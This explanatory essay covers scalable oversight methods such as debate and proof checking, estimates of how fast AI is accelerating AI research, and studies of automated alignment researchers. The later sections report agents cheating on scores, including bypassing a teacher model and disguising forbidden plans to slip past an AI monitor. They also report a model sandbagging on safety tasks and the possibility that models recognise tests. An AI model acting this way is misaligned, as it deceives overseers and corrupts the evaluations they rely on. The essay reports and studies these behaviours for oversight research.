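Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. One of its main proponents is Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute and now chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. He debated Yudkowsky at a conference in August 2026. In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opens by claiming that aligning superintelligence is more or less beyond current human institutions, and Irving strongly disagrees.

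Irving's best-known method is debate, which he proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems take opposite sides of a question. One breaks its case into parts, the other attacks the part that seems weakest, and they keep dividing the disputed part until a person can judge what is left. If an argument has a million basic steps and each round halves the part in dispute, the debaters need about 20 rounds, and the person judges a single step. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

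In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can settle. A judge whose time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct solution is quick to check, by reading one written argument. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is larger, by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE includes working out who wins from a given position in Hex on a board of any size. A method like this would save reviewers time and let them judge harder questions.

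Real debaters aren't perfect, however. A dishonest one might split a false claim into a thousand plausible steps, one of them wrong, so that its opponent can't find the error either. The opponent may know the conclusion is false, but if it challenged a step at random, it would find the error only one time in a thousand. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote, lists what debate would need in order to reward the right behaviour in training, including a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that the AI explores enough possible answers. Irving says that experiments since the original proposal have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so their results offer little reassurance about the problem. He wants more trials with human participants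 and datasets designed to expose it.

Irving also co-authored the Bowkis paper, which describes what debate can't yet do. Debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, but a safety assessment combines uncertain judgements that depend on one another, and existing methods can't combine these satisfactorily. To give people much less to read, Bowkis and colleagues suggest, among other things, that agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. These agents would be scored on how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone.

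Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to decide whether to trust that solution.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can now avoid most of this checking. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Human referees might have needed months to check such a proof, but a computer could check OpenAI's.

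A proof checker is a program that goes through a formal proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps under a small set of logical rules. This works regardless of the proof's length or its author's motives. People still have to read the theorem and its definitions, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, OpenAI's theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and someone who missed that condition would think the result was stronger than it is. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so reviewing it takes much less time.

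Nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" as a theorem of this kind. The theorem would have to define safe behaviour in every situation the model might meet, which means formalising the outside world and what people want. Researchers can prove narrower results, such as what debate achieves with perfect players, but they still need experiments to find out whether trained models behave enough like those players for the results to apply.

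Tests give weaker assurance than proofs. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 cases, provided real use resembles the tests. Real use may not resemble the tests if the model can tell when people are testing it, or if the company later gives it powers it lacked in the tests. No program can decide whether the tests were realistic enough. Capabilities researchers rarely have formal proofs either, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the properties those researchers want are generally easy to measure.

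### Which alignment work review limits most

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical, conceptual and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct work makes particular AI systems more aligned, for example by auditing their training data or supervising them during training. Cotton-Barratt counts designing metrics as conceptual, although it is often the hardest part of empirical research today.

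For empirical work, the main limit is reviewers' time. Automatic scoring can check many of the results, and better tools or more staff should help with the rest. Cotton-Barratt expects this kind of automation to arrive along with automated capabilities research, because the two need very similar skills, and sees little need to hurry it. But automatic scoring is only as reliable as its metrics. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an early test of AI research agents, covers only tasks that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. It warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

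Conceptual work is the hardest kind to check reliably because it offers no verifiable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt thinks automating it well would come close to solving the alignment problem, since the same systems could prepare the other two kinds of work for automation and establish how far to trust them. But people would first have to recognise that the systems were doing conceptual work well.

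In direct work, AI systems can do much of the auditing and supervision themselves, at volumes no human team could read. Developers might even become better at training aligned models than at measuring their alignment. Cotton-Barratt warns that optimising for the best available metric could then produce a less aligned model than following the developers' best guess about how to train one. Developers would struggle to be very confident that their model was safe, and they would face the same doubt with each new generation.

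## What has been measured so far, and does alignment gain less than capabilities?

In an influential trial from early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026), which describes an attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools.

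The repeat began in August 2025 with 57 developers and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took part again and now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, while the newcomers finished them 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI had dropped out. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 may have contributed. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

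METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question, while their median estimate of the speedup was 3×. The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project hardly needed one. Value is the better measure for estimating a progress multiplier.

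Even the lower figures may be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about this result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures of value. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

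### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic's figures from June 2026 are much higher. The typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff had reported a gain of only 50%.

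Anthropic thinks both the 8× and the 4× overstate the real gain. Lines of code measure the quantity of work but are a poor measure of its quality. Many poll respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases, and Anthropic cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report.

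Still, eight times as much code probably means a good deal more research. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If code has a weight of one-third in the CES formula, output doubles when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, but rises only 1.4-fold when σ is 0.5, which is equivalent to Amdahl's law.

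Anthropic also gives every new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These results show how good AI has become at experiments with a fixed goal and an automatic score. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it isn't an estimate of how much faster Anthropic can train models or do research.

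Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked models for a better next step. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's in 64% of cases. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

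Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and it could limit AI development as a whole if people can't keep up with Claude. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. In a test on past changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

### METR's estimate from inside the company

Productivity per person can differ from the pace of research, so METR also measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the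 true ratio were closer to 1.3× or 3×.

The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

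*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would put AI's contribution at roughly 1.8× if the pace has doubled. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

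However, a doubling is weak evidence about where the ceiling is. Under the CES formula with α = 0.5 and fixed compute, doubling the pace takes 4 times the labour if there is no ceiling and about 5 times if the ceiling is 5.7×. The two cases differ clearly only at much larger amounts of labour. Anthropic's compute has also been growing, which makes them even harder to distinguish.

Outsiders can't check much of the work behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

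The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with the extra speed plausibly coming from AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company told investors only that it might do so imminently.

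### Is the acceleration strong enough to sustain itself?

Progress at twice the old rate could still slow down again once compute and staff stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues get their threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra unit of capability, from three quantities whose product has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (research gain per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

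They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that a model gains about 6.5 index points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, so the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

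Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear help then, and use the 4× from the staff poll as the gain since. That averages about 9% per point, because the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. An average of 15% per point would have required a gain of about 9×.

Several of these inputs are weak. The 4× is a self-estimate that is probably too high, and it covers only people's own tasks, while research effort also includes experiments. Correcting either problem would lower the 9%. But the calculation also assumes the gain was spread evenly over 16 points. If all of it had come in the last 8, the rate over those would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

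The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that instead of the threefold figure, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% would then be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it were growing tenfold, the threshold would rise to about a third. The 6.5 is also right only if better algorithms help models of every size equally, and there is evidence that they help large ones more.

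The calibration is too uncertain in both directions to show whether progress already sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues call it very rough. They think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Two studies of automated alignment researchers

Nobody has made a comparable estimate for alignment research. The nearest evidence comes from two studies of AARs, both from Anthropic's programme for research fellows.

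The April 2026 study used a small version of the problem of how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are. The researchers used a weak model in place of the people and trained a stronger model on what the weak model considered good answers. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached a score of 0.23.

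Nine AARs built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and closed 97% of it. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. The work took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in about 110 hours, so the AARs had roughly seven times as much working time. Anthropic suggests that making so many attempts might compensate for a lack of research taste.

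The methods did less well in other settings. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the AARs had worked on. The second-best worked on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so this isn't strong evidence that AAR methods fail on large models. But Anthropic does think AARs tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. Some AARs also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the teacher.

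In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AARs built on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in data. Five AARs worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An AAR would write up a training method, submit its code to an AI monitor for approval, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and get back a score. The best methods reduced all ten failures, on benchmarks the AARs hadn't worked on and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

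Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the AARs could revise their methods many times, while the researchers couldn't see their scores and try again. The AARs' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would be expected to put the top score more than two and a half standard errors above their true quality. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

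They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. Most of the cheating consisted of retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. A few attempts disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor.

Automatic scoring also accepted methods that did some damage. The rules disqualified any method that significantly harmed a model's general abilities, but the tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A person would have to decide whether that loss was acceptable.

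Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what a company would need. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve the alignment of an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a better sign for large models than the April result. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training.

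### Why alignment might gain more, or less

Experiments that need little compute are alignment research's main advantage. At half an hour each, the 1,601 attempts in the August study would have taken about 800 chip-hours of training, or a little over a month on a single chip. That is a tiny amount of compute for an AI company, though it excludes running the agents and the tests. Capabilities researchers also run small experiments, but they often need a much larger one to learn whether an idea improves a frontier model.

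If results on small models don't carry over to large ones, as in the April study, alignment researchers will also need large models. The pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate, in which extra labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments, could then apply to alignment too. But testing an alignment method on a large model doesn't always require training one from scratch. The winning method for Opus 4.8 used only about 2,400 training examples on an existing model. Compute should limit this kind of work less than it limits capabilities research, at least for teams with access to the company's models.

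The compute bottleneck could become tighter for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Showing that a single fix keeps the failure rate below about one in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests without a failure. If each test takes a day, that is 3,000 days of agent time. A company could run the tests in parallel, but it would still have to pay for the compute. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

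Capabilities researchers also have more ready-made ways to score their work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) notes that benchmarks already exist for AI's ability to improve AI, while those for safety research are small and cover only parts of the field. Better safety benchmarks would let agents do more of the checkable work, but some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number.

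Models are also worse at open-ended work. In June 2026 Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and people in judging which goals to pursue, but also early signs of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. They also cite work by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) that found weaknesses in models' research taste and execution.

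Conceptual alignment research depends heavily on such judgement. Capabilities research has some open-ended work too, and the doubling METR measured covers only well-specified tasks, so capabilities research may also gain less than the benchmarks suggest.

According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety research tasks. If a model did this only on safety work, it would speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, however much compute or review time the alignment team had. A good benchmark could help reveal the difference if the model didn't recognise it as a test.

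The AAR studies give no reason to expect a smaller gain in the checkable part of alignment research than in capabilities research, and the gain could be larger because the experiments are cheap. The hard-to-check part will probably gain less, and a company needs that part to decide whether a model is safe. How far alignment falls behind overall depends on how researchers divide their time between the two parts, which no company has published. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers how much more valuable AI has made their employees' work. Asking the managers of alignment and capabilities teams separately would give at least a rough comparison.
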